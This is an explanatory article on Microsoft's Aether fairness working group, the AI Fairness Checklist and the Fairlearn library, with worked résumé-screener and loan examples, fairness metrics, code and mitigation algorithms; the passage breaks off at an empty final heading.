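# Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist and Fairlearn: the fairness work of the Aether Committee

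## Aether's fairness group and the harms it set out to reduce

Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) is Microsoft's internal advisory committee on responsible AI. One of its working groups dealt with bias and fairness, meaning the ways an AI system can serve or treat some groups of people worse than others. Two public tools have ties to that working group. The AI Fairness Checklist, which Microsoft researchers released in 2020, is a set of prompts for teams that design and ship AI products. Fairlearn is an open-source Python library that data scientists use to compare a model's results across groups of people and, if they choose, to try to reduce the gaps.

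### The committee and the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft dates Aether's establishment to 2016 in its 2020 brochure, *Our approach to responsible AI*, but dates its launch to 2017 on a later web page. The *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website explains both dates. Horvitz, who has chaired the committee, and Brad Smith, now Microsoft's president, founded it in 2016, and the page counts 2017 as its first year. Chief executive Satya Nadella publicly announced Aether as a new committee in March 2018, which sometimes adds to the confusion (Redmond Channel Partner, 2018).

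Aether's members come from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) reported that more than 100 employees were involved, with Smith and Harry Shum, then head of AI and research, leading at the executive level. Smaller groups, co-chaired by experts, do much of the work. By 2020 there were six, covering sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, the intelligibility of AI systems, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practices. These groups study open problems, write guidance for product teams and build tools.

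In its early years, Aether's sensitive uses group set up a review for AI applications that could injure people, affect their legal position or life chances, or restrict their human rights. Those reviews led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others. In 2019 the committee helped to create the Office of Responsible AI, led by Aether's former chief counsel, Natasha Crampton. The new office took over the review and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal requirements for AI development.

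Since then, the Office of Responsible AI has set company-wide rules, prepared teams and customers to follow them, handled sensitive cases and worked on public policy. Aether advises the office, the senior leadership and other teams. According to Microsoft's training material on governance, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive matters. A tool from an Aether working group is therefore only advice on its own, and any duty a Microsoft team has to assess fairness comes from the office's rules.

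### The fairness group and Microsoft Research

The group's best-known member is Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, who co-chaired it. According to Microsoft, she now also leads a team there that works on measuring generative AI systems. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) thanks Mike Philips in particular, along with Horvitz, Crampton, Saleema Amershi, Jacquelyn Krones, Peter Bailey, Steve Sweetman, Eric Charran and Craig Shank, "as well as other past and present members" of the group. The word "other" implies that these nine were members, though some of them also had posts elsewhere in Aether.

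The checklist was only partly the group's work. Wallach, her colleague Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and others in the group put together a starter version, as Microsoft's *Fairness and interpretability in AI* recounts. A Microsoft Research study then turned it into the published checklist. Michael Madaio, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and a summer intern at the time, ran the study with Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and Luke Stark.

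Fairlearn's code has an even looser tie to Aether. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research started the project in 2018 as a Python package to accompany a research paper, "A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification". The Aether fairness group contributed to the explanatory material around the code. Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020), by Sarah Bird, Dudík, Wallach and Kathleen Walker, is based on materials from the group, Fairlearn's contributors and others.

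Microsoft's 2020 brochure nonetheless lists Fairlearn among the tools that Aether's working groups had put into use. In an overview of Microsoft's research on responsible AI, Amershi, Kamar and colleagues credit both tools to Microsoft researchers, who partnered with the Azure machine learning team on Fairlearn. They say Aether supported and coordinated several such research efforts. Their account fits the history of the code better, and the overlap in people explains the brochure's account.

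### Unfairness as harm to people

A model can behave unfairly for many reasons. Its training data may reflect prejudices in society, or the team may have built its own assumptions into the design. A model can also be unfair without any prejudice being involved, because the data include too few examples of some group or the interface ignores what that group needs. Bird and her co-authors point out in Microsoft's white paper that these causes overlap and often worsen one another, so they are hard to tell apart. They therefore define unfairness by its impact on people, as fairness-related harm, rather than by its cause.

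If a face recogniser keeps failing on certain skin tones, its users are worse off whatever the cause. A team therefore cannot clear its product by showing that nobody meant harm or that the flaw came only from too little data.

Even with this definition, someone has to decide which differences between groups are unfair, and a team that has established a harm must look for its source before it can choose a remedy.

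Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, trace this way of looking at fairness to a 2017 lecture by the researcher Kate Crawford. The white paper describes five types of harm, with an example of each:

- Allocation harm: a system unfairly gives or withholds opportunities, resources or information. A résumé screener that learned from the current staff of technology companies, where women are scarce, may keep jobs from women.
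- Quality-of-service harm: a system works less well for some people than for others, like the face recogniser above.
- Stereotyping: a translation system turns the Turkish "O bir hemşire", which has no gender, into "She is a nurse".
- Denigration: a chatbot picks up hate speech from malicious users and repeats it.
- Over- or under-representation, including erasure: an image search for "chief executive officer" returns mostly pictures of men.

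Stereotyping, denigration and skewed representation concern how a system portrays a group, and researchers call them representational harms. One system can cause several types of harm at once. Bird and her co-authors warn against dismissing the milder ones, because many small harms together can wear people down or make them feel singled out.

Both the white paper and the preamble to Madaio et al.'s *AI Fairness Checklist* state that "it is not possible to fully 'debias' a system". This follows from the view that fairness is sociotechnical, meaning that it arises from society and technology together, so code alone cannot ensure it. To debias a system completely, a team would have to find and remove every source of unfairness, and many lie outside the model. Some are in the society that produced the data, and some are in the team's own decisions. Others appear only after release, when people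 use the system in circumstances that nobody tested.

Madaio et al. note that no single definition of fairness suits every application and that priorities often compete. They set the more modest goal of detecting and reducing harm as far as possible. Weerts and colleagues add that this may sometimes mean arguing against deploying the system at all.

### What practitioners said they lacked

While Fairlearn was still a companion to a paper, some of the same researchers were asking product teams what they needed. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in May 2019, describes what they believed was the first systematic study of those needs in industry. Kenneth Holstein, of Carnegie Mellon, began the study as a summer intern at Microsoft Research, and Dudík and Wallach were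 among the co-authors.

The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies. They began with short interviews of six product managers. The other 29 people, in roles from engineer to designer, gave interviews of 40 to 60 minutes covering each stage of their work, from collecting data to fixing problems. The interviewers asked them to recall times when they had run into a fairness issue, and what they would have asked an all-knowing oracle at those moments. The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners anonymously to see how common the interview themes were.

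Most teams worked reactively. One software engineer said, "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Of the respondents who answered the question, 49% said their team had found possible fairness issues in its products. Of those whose teams had found none, 80% suspected they might have missed some. Few teams had the means to check. About a quarter of respondents received questions about measurement, and only 23% of these said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had fairness metrics, while 20% said the same about running automated fairness tests. Employers did not push teams on fairness either. While 21% of respondents said their team prioritised it "a lot" or "a great deal", 36% said "not at all".

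The survey also asked which kinds of support would help. The table gives some of the answers. Not everyone saw every item, because later questions depended on earlier ones.

| Support | Rated it at least "very" useful | Share of respondents who saw the question |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing without demographic data on individuals | 70% | 69% |
| Pooling knowledge of fairness issues across teams | 67% | 71% |
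| Designing test sets that reveal unfairness | 66% | 70% |
| Identifying which groups to consider | 62% | 80% |
| Finding further instances of a known issue | 62% | 70% |
| Communication between model developers and data collectors | 52% | 79% |

Several of these needs did not match the research of the time. Academics had concentrated on algorithms that correct a model while treating its training data as fixed, whereas practitioners mostly looked for fixes in the data. Among the 21% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness issue, collecting more training data was the most common attempt, at 73%. Academic auditing methods usually required a team to know each person's sex or race, and many teams did not. One team in automated hiring built a model to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, found it buggy and decided against using it.

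The interviews also revealed problems that no adjustment to a model would have solved. One image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so its team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". A web search team tried to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly white men, and learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" results. Choosing which groups to consider was also hard. A technical director noted that for software that grades writing, the relevant groups may be native and non-native speakers rather than the usual categories of gender or ethnicity.

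The percentages are not estimates for the whole industry, because Holstein and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and, for the interviews, deliberately approached teams whose products had drawn press coverage for unfairness. They acknowledge that participants may have been unusually motivated. If anything, this strengthens the finding about missing metrics, since less motivated teams are unlikely to be better equipped. The researchers promised not to link findings to companies, so the study cannot show how Microsoft's teams compared with the rest.

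### From those needs to two tools

One interviewee in the Holstein study came close to asking for a fairness checklist, saying that developers go through a checklist for accuracy, "but there isn't anything like that" for fairness. Wallach, however, says she got the idea from a podcast episode about checklists. After she took on the Aether group, people in industry, universities and nonprofits kept asking her why she didn't just build software that would find unfairness at the press of a button. After listening to the podcast, she concluded that people in technology companies wanted a framework for thinking about fairness, and asked for software because that was how they knew to ask for structure. Madaio and colleagues cite the Holstein study as evidence that existing tools did not match practitioners' needs, and they involved 48 practitioners from 12 companies in designing the checklist.

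Fairlearn changed course for similar reasons. The original package only reduced unfairness in binary classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, such as "lend" and "don't lend". Researchers studied that problem a great deal, but when Dudík, Wallach and their collaborators took the package to industry, they found that practitioners rarely needed it. Many were working on regression (predicting a quantity) or ranking instead, and most needed to assess their systems before any algorithm could help, starting with whether the systems harmed anyone and whom. Fairlearn's maintainers say this finding made assessment and worked examples central to the project, which grew quickly in the second half of 2019 as people from Azure's machine learning team and Microsoft Research joined.

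The new emphasis addressed some of the complaints in the Holstein study better than others. Teams without metrics now had a library to compute them, but those without demographic data gained much less, because Fairlearn's main assessment tool splits results by a sensitive feature, such as sex or age, that the user has to supply. Fairlearn also directly addresses only allocation and quality-of-service harms, while interviewees who worked on search, chatbots and image captions had often struggled with representational harms.

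The checklist covers all five types of harm, and its makers intended teams to use it alongside software such as Fairlearn. It is also useful before anyone runs the software, because Fairlearn can compare groups only after a team has worked out which groups its system might harm.

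## Working through the AI Fairness Checklist

The AI Fairness Checklist is six pages long. For most items, the team examines part of the system, discusses whom it could harm and decides what to change. None of the items is a yes-or-no question. Madaio et al. describe them as a starting point for teams to customise, and warn that completing them "will not guarantee fairness".

### How the researchers made it

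In 2019, Madaio and colleagues held 14 interviews about how practitioners handled fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. They then brought the Aether group's starter version to two rounds of workshops with 38 participants. People stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items their team would find especially easy or hard. After the first round, the researchers revised the draft and sketched storyboards of teams using a checklist well or badly. Participants in the second round discussed these storyboards.

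The 48 practitioners in the study worked on 37 products, services or consulting engagements. Fifteen were product or program managers, and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The resulting paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2020.

The 48 participants contributed as people who work on AI systems, not as people harmed by them. The checklist therefore reflects what teams thought they needed and could manage. Each team still has to find out what affected people want.

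### What it owes to pilots, surgeons and engineers

Other professions had already learned that people can ignore or misuse a checklist. Several airline crashes in the 1980s followed such misuse. Researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items they thought other checks already covered. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own crews. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Madaio and colleagues concluded that practitioners should help design a checklist and that it should fit how they already work.

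The AI Fairness Checklist draws on structural engineering for its content. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have talked. In Radical AI's podcast interview *Checklists and Principles and Values, Oh My!*, Madaio gives the example of soil that differs from what the plans assumed. A checklist can then put the people who surveyed the soil in touch with the engineers responsible for the foundation. A pilot's checklist, by contrast, is mainly a reminder of known steps, such as lowering the landing gear. An AI team often doesn't know the risks in advance, and people may disagree about what a fair result would be.

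This model suits the problem, but little evidence supports it. Researchers have studied checklists extensively in aviation and medicine, but Madaio and colleagues found little research on whether structural engineering checklists work. The best support for a checklist that starts conversations comes from surgery. After hospitals introduced checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

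### The six stages

The checklist covers a system from first idea to routine use. For each stage, it suggests pause points at moments when a team already stops to review its work, so the team does not need to schedule a separate fairness meeting.

| Stage | Suggested pause points | Some of the team's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Envisioning meetings, "pre-mortem" screenings, product approval meetings | Consider whether the system should exist and whether it should use AI; work out who might benefit or suffer |
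| Define | Specification, game plan and design reviews | Plan the system and its data; set fairness criteria and decide how far results may deviate from them |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Document the data's limitations; test the prototype against the criteria and with diverse users |
| Build | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews, release reviews | Repeat the tests on the production system; update the documentation |
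| Launch | Release review, code reviews | Decide how to handle complaints and when to withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews, code reviews | Watch for unexpected users, attacks and worsening results; revisit earlier items as social norms change |

Much of the checklist repeats the same sequence. The team defines something, such as a dataset, and examines it for possible harms to each group. It then asks affected people, outside experts and colleagues for their views, and revises its plans. If it cannot remove a harm, it documents why and considers stopping.

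Sixteen items end with some version of that last instruction. Twelve are about aborting development, one is about aborting deployment, and three, which apply after release, are about rolling back the system or shutting it down. The wording is always "consider", so the checklist by itself never obliges a team to stop.

Teams should also test with users even when a system meets all its fairness criteria, because the criteria cover only the harms someone thought of. For the same reason, the preamble advises looking at overlapping groups, such as older women, who may fare badly even when results for women and for older people each look acceptable.

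### An example: a résumé screener

Suppose a company is building a screener that ranks applicants for customer-support jobs and shortlists the top-ranked ones for recruiters. The company, its answers and its figures are invented.

At the envision stage, the team looks for harms to each group the system may affect. An answer such as "Possible bias against some applicants. We will use diverse data" would be empty, because nobody could act on it or later show that it was wrong.

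A good answer names groups and explains how they could be harmed. Applicants who took time off to care for children may rank low because the model learned from past employees with unbroken careers. Applicants writing in a second language may rank low even though they would do the job well. The team talks to people from both groups and learns that many would prefer a short skills test. It decides to try the test alongside the screener, and records that it will drop the screener if the test works just as well.

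At the define stage, the team sets fairness criteria specific enough that a result could show the model fails them, unlike "The model will treat all groups fairly." In a good answer, the team plans to have two recruiters judge 2,000 past applications without seeing the screener's rankings. Among the applicants they consider qualified, the share shortlisted should differ by no more than five percentage points between people with and without a career break. The team explains why it chose five points. It also notes that recruiters may undervalue people with career breaks, and arranges for someone outside recruitment to check a sample of their judgements.

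Some real teams don't get this far. Practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) described checking for fairness ad hoc or not at all, and one said, "we didn't have any metrics".

At the prototype stage, the team tests the screener and finds that it shortlists 80% of qualified applicants without a career break and 68% of those with one. A good answer gives both figures and states that the 12-point gap exceeds the limit, while an empty one would be "Fairness assessed. Minor gaps found. Will monitor." The team traces much of the gap to a feature that counts months in the latest job. Without that feature, the screener shortlists 78% and 74%, and the 4-point gap is within the limit.

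The team then tries the whole system with volunteers, and a blind volunteer using a screen reader cannot upload a résumé. The test on past applications could not have revealed this because it covered only the steps after the upload. The team fixes the form before continuing.

The good answers are longer than the empty ones, but they are good because they let an outsider see what the team did, disagree with it, and check later whether the team kept its word.

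### Adapting the checklist

In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Because only three had used it before, many of their answers describe what they expected to happen.

Most participants thought a product, program or project manager should lead the work, because these managers already handled compliance. The manager would ask data scientists which items applied. One participant who had used the checklist in health care also wanted clinicians, nurses and billing staff to take part. Others wanted to add the legal requirements of their field or group the items by theme instead of by stage. A participant in a policy role suggested attaching the items to existing reviews, such as those for privacy, to avoid "review fatigue". The researchers caution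 that fairness concerns could then get lost among privacy concerns.

Someone must also turn the items into tasks, each with a person responsible and a deadline, which can be hard. The policy participant loved the prompt about whom a system gives power to and takes power from, but expected colleagues to ask, "What's something actionable?" For the résumé screener, a manager could make the prompt actionable by assigning someone to ask five recruiters whether they would feel free to overrule the ranking. Project-management software usually treats a task as finished once somebody closes it, but a team may need to repeat fairness work whenever the system changes.

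Many teams now build on a model that another company trained. They may join the process partway through and know little about the training data. They have to decide which checklist items they can complete and which only their supplier could.

Adapting the checklist can itself be useful. Participants expected it to make colleagues more alert to possible harms and give them a common vocabulary. One consultant, who had used a different ethics checklist, said an early discussion saved explanation later, because the team could point back to its decision to measure disparities when someone asked why a model included race or gender.

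Participants were much less sure who should decide that an item was done. One who had used the checklist wanted a suitably trained adviser to read the answers and point out gaps, but most participants thought nobody in their organisation had enough expertise. It was also unclear who could stop a project after a bad result. Another participant feared that if a compliance officer imposed the checklist, people would "just do it as busywork".

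A team can avoid some of this confusion by naming three people at the start: one to adapt the items, one to review the answers, and one with the authority to halt a release. The manager responsible for shipping on time should not be the only reviewer, because that manager has an obvious reason to approve the work.

### The box-ticking objection

The most common worry among the 2020 participants was that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. One said that highly procedural processes produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another recalled people who had completed security checklists and then wrongly assumed they were safe. A third warned that teams could easily game any item that required them to meet a number, "without making things more fair".

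Madaio and colleagues reply that their checklist items prompt discussion and set no thresholds. Teams "scrutinize" a design and define their own criteria, so there is no common number to game. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework with its own checklist, addresses the worry about box-ticking similarly, by having participants work through the questions in groups with time for debate.

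This reply deals with gaming better than with empty answers. If the checklist had a fixed threshold, a reviewer could at least verify that a team had met it, but with an open prompt the reviewer may struggle to tell a serious discussion from two lines written afterwards.

Authors at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, had to complete a checklist of 23 questions about responsible research and explain many of their answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 responses. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations for answering "no" were missing or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure, since "Not applicable to our work" may be correct. Authors also fill in the form for a paper, whereas a product team can return to its answers over months. Even so, the result suggests that asking for explanations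 does not ensure much thought when nobody enforces a standard.

The fairness checklist offers a partial remedy by having the team decide, at the define stage, how much deviation from its criteria it will accept. If the team records that limit before testing, as the résumé team did with its five points, a reviewer can hold the team to it. The team could still choose a lax limit, but it would have to defend that choice in writing without knowing the result. This works only for harms the team can measure, so it can't set such a limit for a question like who gains power from the system.

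### Pressures on the team

Answering the checklist well takes time, but companies often reward speed. "I get paid to go fast," one participant told Madaio and colleagues in the 2020 study. Fairness work rarely improved the metrics companies used to judge their teams, so managers found it hard to justify.

This problem has persisted. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners in some studies feared that the lack of resources would reduce their reviews to "check-the-box" exercises.

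One participant in the 2020 study suggested that a vice president review a quarterly list rating each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. That would give managers a reason to care about fairness, but it could also encourage them to just look good on paper. Another participant thought the way companies rewarded managers already encouraged this.

People who object can also suffer for it. A participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried about their careers. A checklist may help, because someone who raises a listed question is only following the process. Participants had seen this with accessibility. Once there was a checklist, teams took even one person's request for a review seriously, and they eventually began holding back products that failed. Participants thought fairness would need similar backing from leadership.

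Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, are more sceptical. They had three company teams and one activist group play a game about what could go wrong with AI, then interviewed the players about their usual discussions. Power within the group and ideas about what was in "scope" affected whether people felt able to object. The researchers also warn that a checklist may confine discussion to the problems it lists. Microsoft's checklist partly guards against this because it includes the question of whether the system should exist, though a junior employee may find it hard to answer "no" in front of a manager.

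Most workshop participants also expected difficulty consulting affected people because they lacked resources or suitable methods. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher working on predictive policing who consults the police but not the communities they patrol. A later paper, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), again found too little contact with affected people, and business pressures that put customers ahead of marginalised groups. A résumé screener's paying customer is the employer, so applicants' interests are easy to neglect.

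After launch, teams typically tracked speed, revenue and adoption but not fairness, even if they had assessed fairness beforehand. Monitoring was harder still for consultants, because they handed the finished system to a client. The researchers kept the checklist items on monitoring and outside consultation, knowing that many teams would struggle with them. A team may therefore leave these items incomplete because it lacks access or money, and it should record which.

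### Evidence that it works

In 2020 Madaio and colleagues planned to evaluate the checklist in pilot studies with teams. No published trial appears to have compared teams that use it with teams that don't, so its effect on harm remains unknown.

The wider field has the same weakness. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. The reviewers, who include Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, cite the 2024 customisation study as a sign that practitioners now build fairness checklists into their work. But only three of that study's 13 participants were previous users, so it is weak evidence of a trend. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) notes that organisations shape how people use such tools, so it is uncertain how effective the tools are in practice.

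In the most relevant experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), about 400 AI programmers built models to predict people's maths performance, some using training data with realistic sampling flaws and others using data without them. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) reports that simple reminders about algorithmic bias were among the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer. This gives some reason to think that a well-timed prompt can change technical work. However, the programmers had a single set task, whereas a product team would have to keep using the checklist through six stages and act on what it found, even when that delayed a launch.

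## Measuring and reducing gaps between groups with Fairlearn

Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms change a model's data, training or outputs to shrink a gap between groups. Teams should assess the model first, because they have to specify which gap the algorithm should shrink.

### Choosing the harm, the groups and the metric

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. A team following the steps in Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* first names the harm. Rejecting people who would have repaid is an allocation harm. Approving people who then default can hurt them too, because the default may ruin their credit record.

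Next, the team chooses the groups. Some sensitive features, such as skin tone, vary continuously, so the team has to divide them into bands. Badly chosen bands can hide a gap.

The choice of metric should depend on the harm being measured. A transcription system could be measured by the share of words it gets wrong, and the lender's model by the share of creditworthy applicants it rejects. The lender may not have the data for this, because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. It would then need a substitute measure that it has reason to trust.

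Fairlearn's main tool for disaggregated evaluation, which means computing a performance measure separately for each group, is a Python class called MetricFrame. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions, the sensitive feature and one or more metrics:

```python
from fairlearn.metrics import (
    MetricFrame, count, selection_rate,
    true_positive_rate, false_positive_rate)

results = MetricFrame(
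    metrics={"selected": selection_rate,
             "TPR": true_positive_rate,
             "FPR": false_positive_rate,
             "n": count},
    y_true=would_repay,
    y_pred=approved,
    sensitive_features=group)

results.by_group       # one row per group
results.difference()   # largest gap for each metric
```

### A loan example

In this invented example, the lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and knows who would repay.

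| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 28 | |
| Would not repay, but approved | 6 | 12 | |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants approved) | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| True positive rate (share approved among those who would repay) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate (share approved among those who would not) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

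Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Fairlearn's `demographic_parity_difference` subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, which gives 0.20 here. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. As Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains, `equalized_odds_difference` calculates both gaps and returns the larger, which is again 0.20.

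The two results match only by coincidence. The first compares how often each group gets a loan. The second compares how often the model rejects people who would repay, which is 30% of the time in group B and 10% in group A.

A perfect predictor would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. Its equalized odds difference would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.20 because the groups repay at different rates.

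If the lender insisted on equal selection rates, even this predictor would have to make mistakes. If it approved 50 people in each group, it would reject 10 people in group A who would repay and approve 10 in group B who would not, making 20 errors in 200 decisions. Approving any other equal number from each group would produce at least as many errors.

A lender can also satisfy demographic parity while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, a weakness that Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) note in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. If the lender picked 50 people from group B at random, about 30 of them would default. Group B would then have a worse repayment record, which could count against later applicants.

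Demographic parity still makes sense when a team distrusts the recorded outcomes or thinks they result from injustice. A team that uses equalized odds accepts those outcomes as correct. If earlier lenders charged group B higher interest, they may have caused some of its defaults, and a model could satisfy equalized odds while perpetuating the harm. Fairlearn's maintainers suggest equalized odds when the historical data are sound and both kinds of error matter about equally. Equal opportunity, a looser criterion, compares only true positive rates and suits cases where wrongful approvals do little harm.

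A lender has to set and justify its own limit on the gap between groups, as the checklist's define stage requires. Some teams instead use the "four-fifths rule": they divide the lowest selection rate by the highest and call any result above 80% fair. The lender's ratio is 67%, so it would fail. The rule comes from US federal employment regulation, where a ratio below 80% is only initial evidence of discrimination, and Fairlearn's maintainers say it has no validity outside that setting.

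### Small and overlapping groups

With 200 applicants, much of the difference the lender sees between the groups could be due to chance. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.36 for the gap in true positive rates. For the gap in false positive rates, the interval runs from about 0.10 against group A to 0.20 against group B, so it is unclear which group has the higher rate.

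MetricFrame can estimate such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the metrics on each. According to Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation*, about 100 samples can be enough for a reasonable estimate. Drawing more samples makes the interval steadier but cannot correct for data that misrepresent the real applicants. The page also warns against treating overlapping intervals as proof that two groups fare equally, since the overlap may only mean that the team needs more data.

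The problem gets worse when a team looks at intersecting groups, such as older women. MetricFrame accepts several sensitive features at once and reports every combination. The example in Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* splits 18 people into six combinations, some with only two members, and the true positive rates range from 0 to 1. The maintainers therefore recommend always reporting the number of people in each group. A team that checks many small groups will also find some large gaps by chance, so it should use a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

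Sometimes a team needs to split the data by something other than a sensitive feature. In 1973, men applying to graduate school at Berkeley were more likely than women to get in, but women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Within departments, the pattern mostly disappeared or reversed. MetricFrame handles such cases with control features. The lender could compare groups A and B within each income band. It should do so cautiously, because past discrimination may have affected incomes, and controlling for income could then hide the effects of that discrimination.

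### Before, during or after training

Once a team has found a gap that matters, it can intervene at different points. These three algorithms show the main choices, though Fairlearn has others, including one that trains a neural network against an adversary that predicts the sensitive feature.

| Algorithm | When it acts | In its favour | Needs the sensitive feature for each decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
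| CorrelationRemover | Before training | Simple, and works with any model trained afterwards | Yes |
| ExponentiatedGradient | During training | Supports many criteria and lets the team choose how large a gap to allow | No |
| ThresholdOptimizer | After training | Needs no retraining and aims to close the gap completely | Yes |

CorrelationRemover uses linear regression to predict each ordinary input, such as income, from the sensitive feature. It subtracts the predicted part, keeps the remainder, and drops the sensitive column. Even if group A earns more on average, the adjusted incomes have the same average in both groups. The alpha setting controls how much of the correlation is removed. CorrelationRemover removes only linear correlation, so a flexible model may still use group differences in combinations of inputs. It also doesn't limit the gap between groups in the model's decisions,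 so the team has to measure that gap again afterwards.

ThresholdOptimizer chooses a separate cut-off score for each group without changing the model. To match the groups exactly, it often has to choose at random between two cut-offs. In Fairlearn's example, which predicts hospital readmission, a man with a score of 0.108 is always classified as likely to return, while a woman with the same score is classified that way only 37% of the time.

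Equalized odds can require more randomness. Suppose ThresholdOptimizer had the loan model's yes-or-no answers but not its scores. The most accurate way to equalise the odds would be to raise group A's error rates to match group B's. It could ignore the model for a random third of group A and approve 30% of those people at random. On average, group A's true positive rate would fall to 0.70 and its false positive rate would rise to 0.20.

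The equalized odds difference would then be zero, but nobody in group B would be better off, and errors in group A would rise from 12 to 26. Philosophers call this "leveling down". With the full scores, the algorithm can do more to help group B, but it may still level down if the model predicts repayment less well for that group.

### How the reductions method works

ExponentiatedGradient implements the method of Agarwal and colleagues. They call it a reduction because it turns training a fair classifier into a series of ordinary training problems. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can solve these without being modified for fairness.

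The method starts from a constrained problem. Among all the classifiers available, and all random mixtures of them, it looks for the mixture Q with the fewest errors that also keeps the gaps within set limits:

minimise err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c

Here μ(Q) lists averages such as each group's selection rate, the matrix M converts them into gaps, and c lists the limits on those gaps. Demographic parity requires each group's selection rate to stay close to the overall rate. In the loan example, the overall rate is 50%. With a limit of 0.01, group A's rate is 0.09 above the allowed range and group B's is 0.09 below it.

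The next step replaces the hard limits with prices. Each constraint gets a price λ of zero or more, and the method adds the priced violations to the error. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c)

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. A learner picks classifiers to make L small, while an opponent sets the weight on each constraint to make L large. The opponent raises the weight on any constraint the learner violates, so continuing to violate it adds more and more to L.

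In the loan example, an ordinary mistake carries a penalty of 1. Suppose the opponent sets a penalty of 0.1 on group A's excess and 0.1 on group B's shortfall. Since the groups are the same size, the formula adds 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracts 0.2 from the penalty for approving anyone in group B.

| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Weight in the next training round |
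|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Group A, would not repay | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Group B, would repay | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Group B, would not repay | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. The learner retrains on the reweighted data, in which mistakes on creditworthy people in group B and uncreditworthy people in group A now count more. If the adjustment rose above 1, approving a creditworthy person in group A would have a higher cost than rejecting them, and the method would relabel that person as a rejection for training.

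After each round, the opponent measures the violations again and updates the penalties using an exponential formula, which gives the algorithm its name. If a high penalty pushes the learner too far the other way, the penalty then falls. The method averages the classifiers from all the rounds and stops when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained models at random for each decision and uses that model's answer. A mixture of models can meet limits that no single model meets. If one model favours group A by four percentage points and another favours group B by four, using each half the time leaves no gap. But an applicant who applies twice could get different answers.

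Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture comes close to the lowest error possible within the limits, even on new data. The guarantee on the gaps is weaker for smaller groups. It assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, which many practical algorithms do not ensure.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. On test data, it generally matched or beat the alternatives, including an early form of threshold adjustment. Adjusting thresholds removed the gaps but sometimes led to more errors.

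Teams that want a single, predictable model can use GridSearch, a simpler version that trains a model at each of several penalties for gaps between groups, then lets the user choose one of the models. It works well with two groups, but the researchers found that four groups produced too many combinations to search practically.

### Using the sensitive feature for decisions

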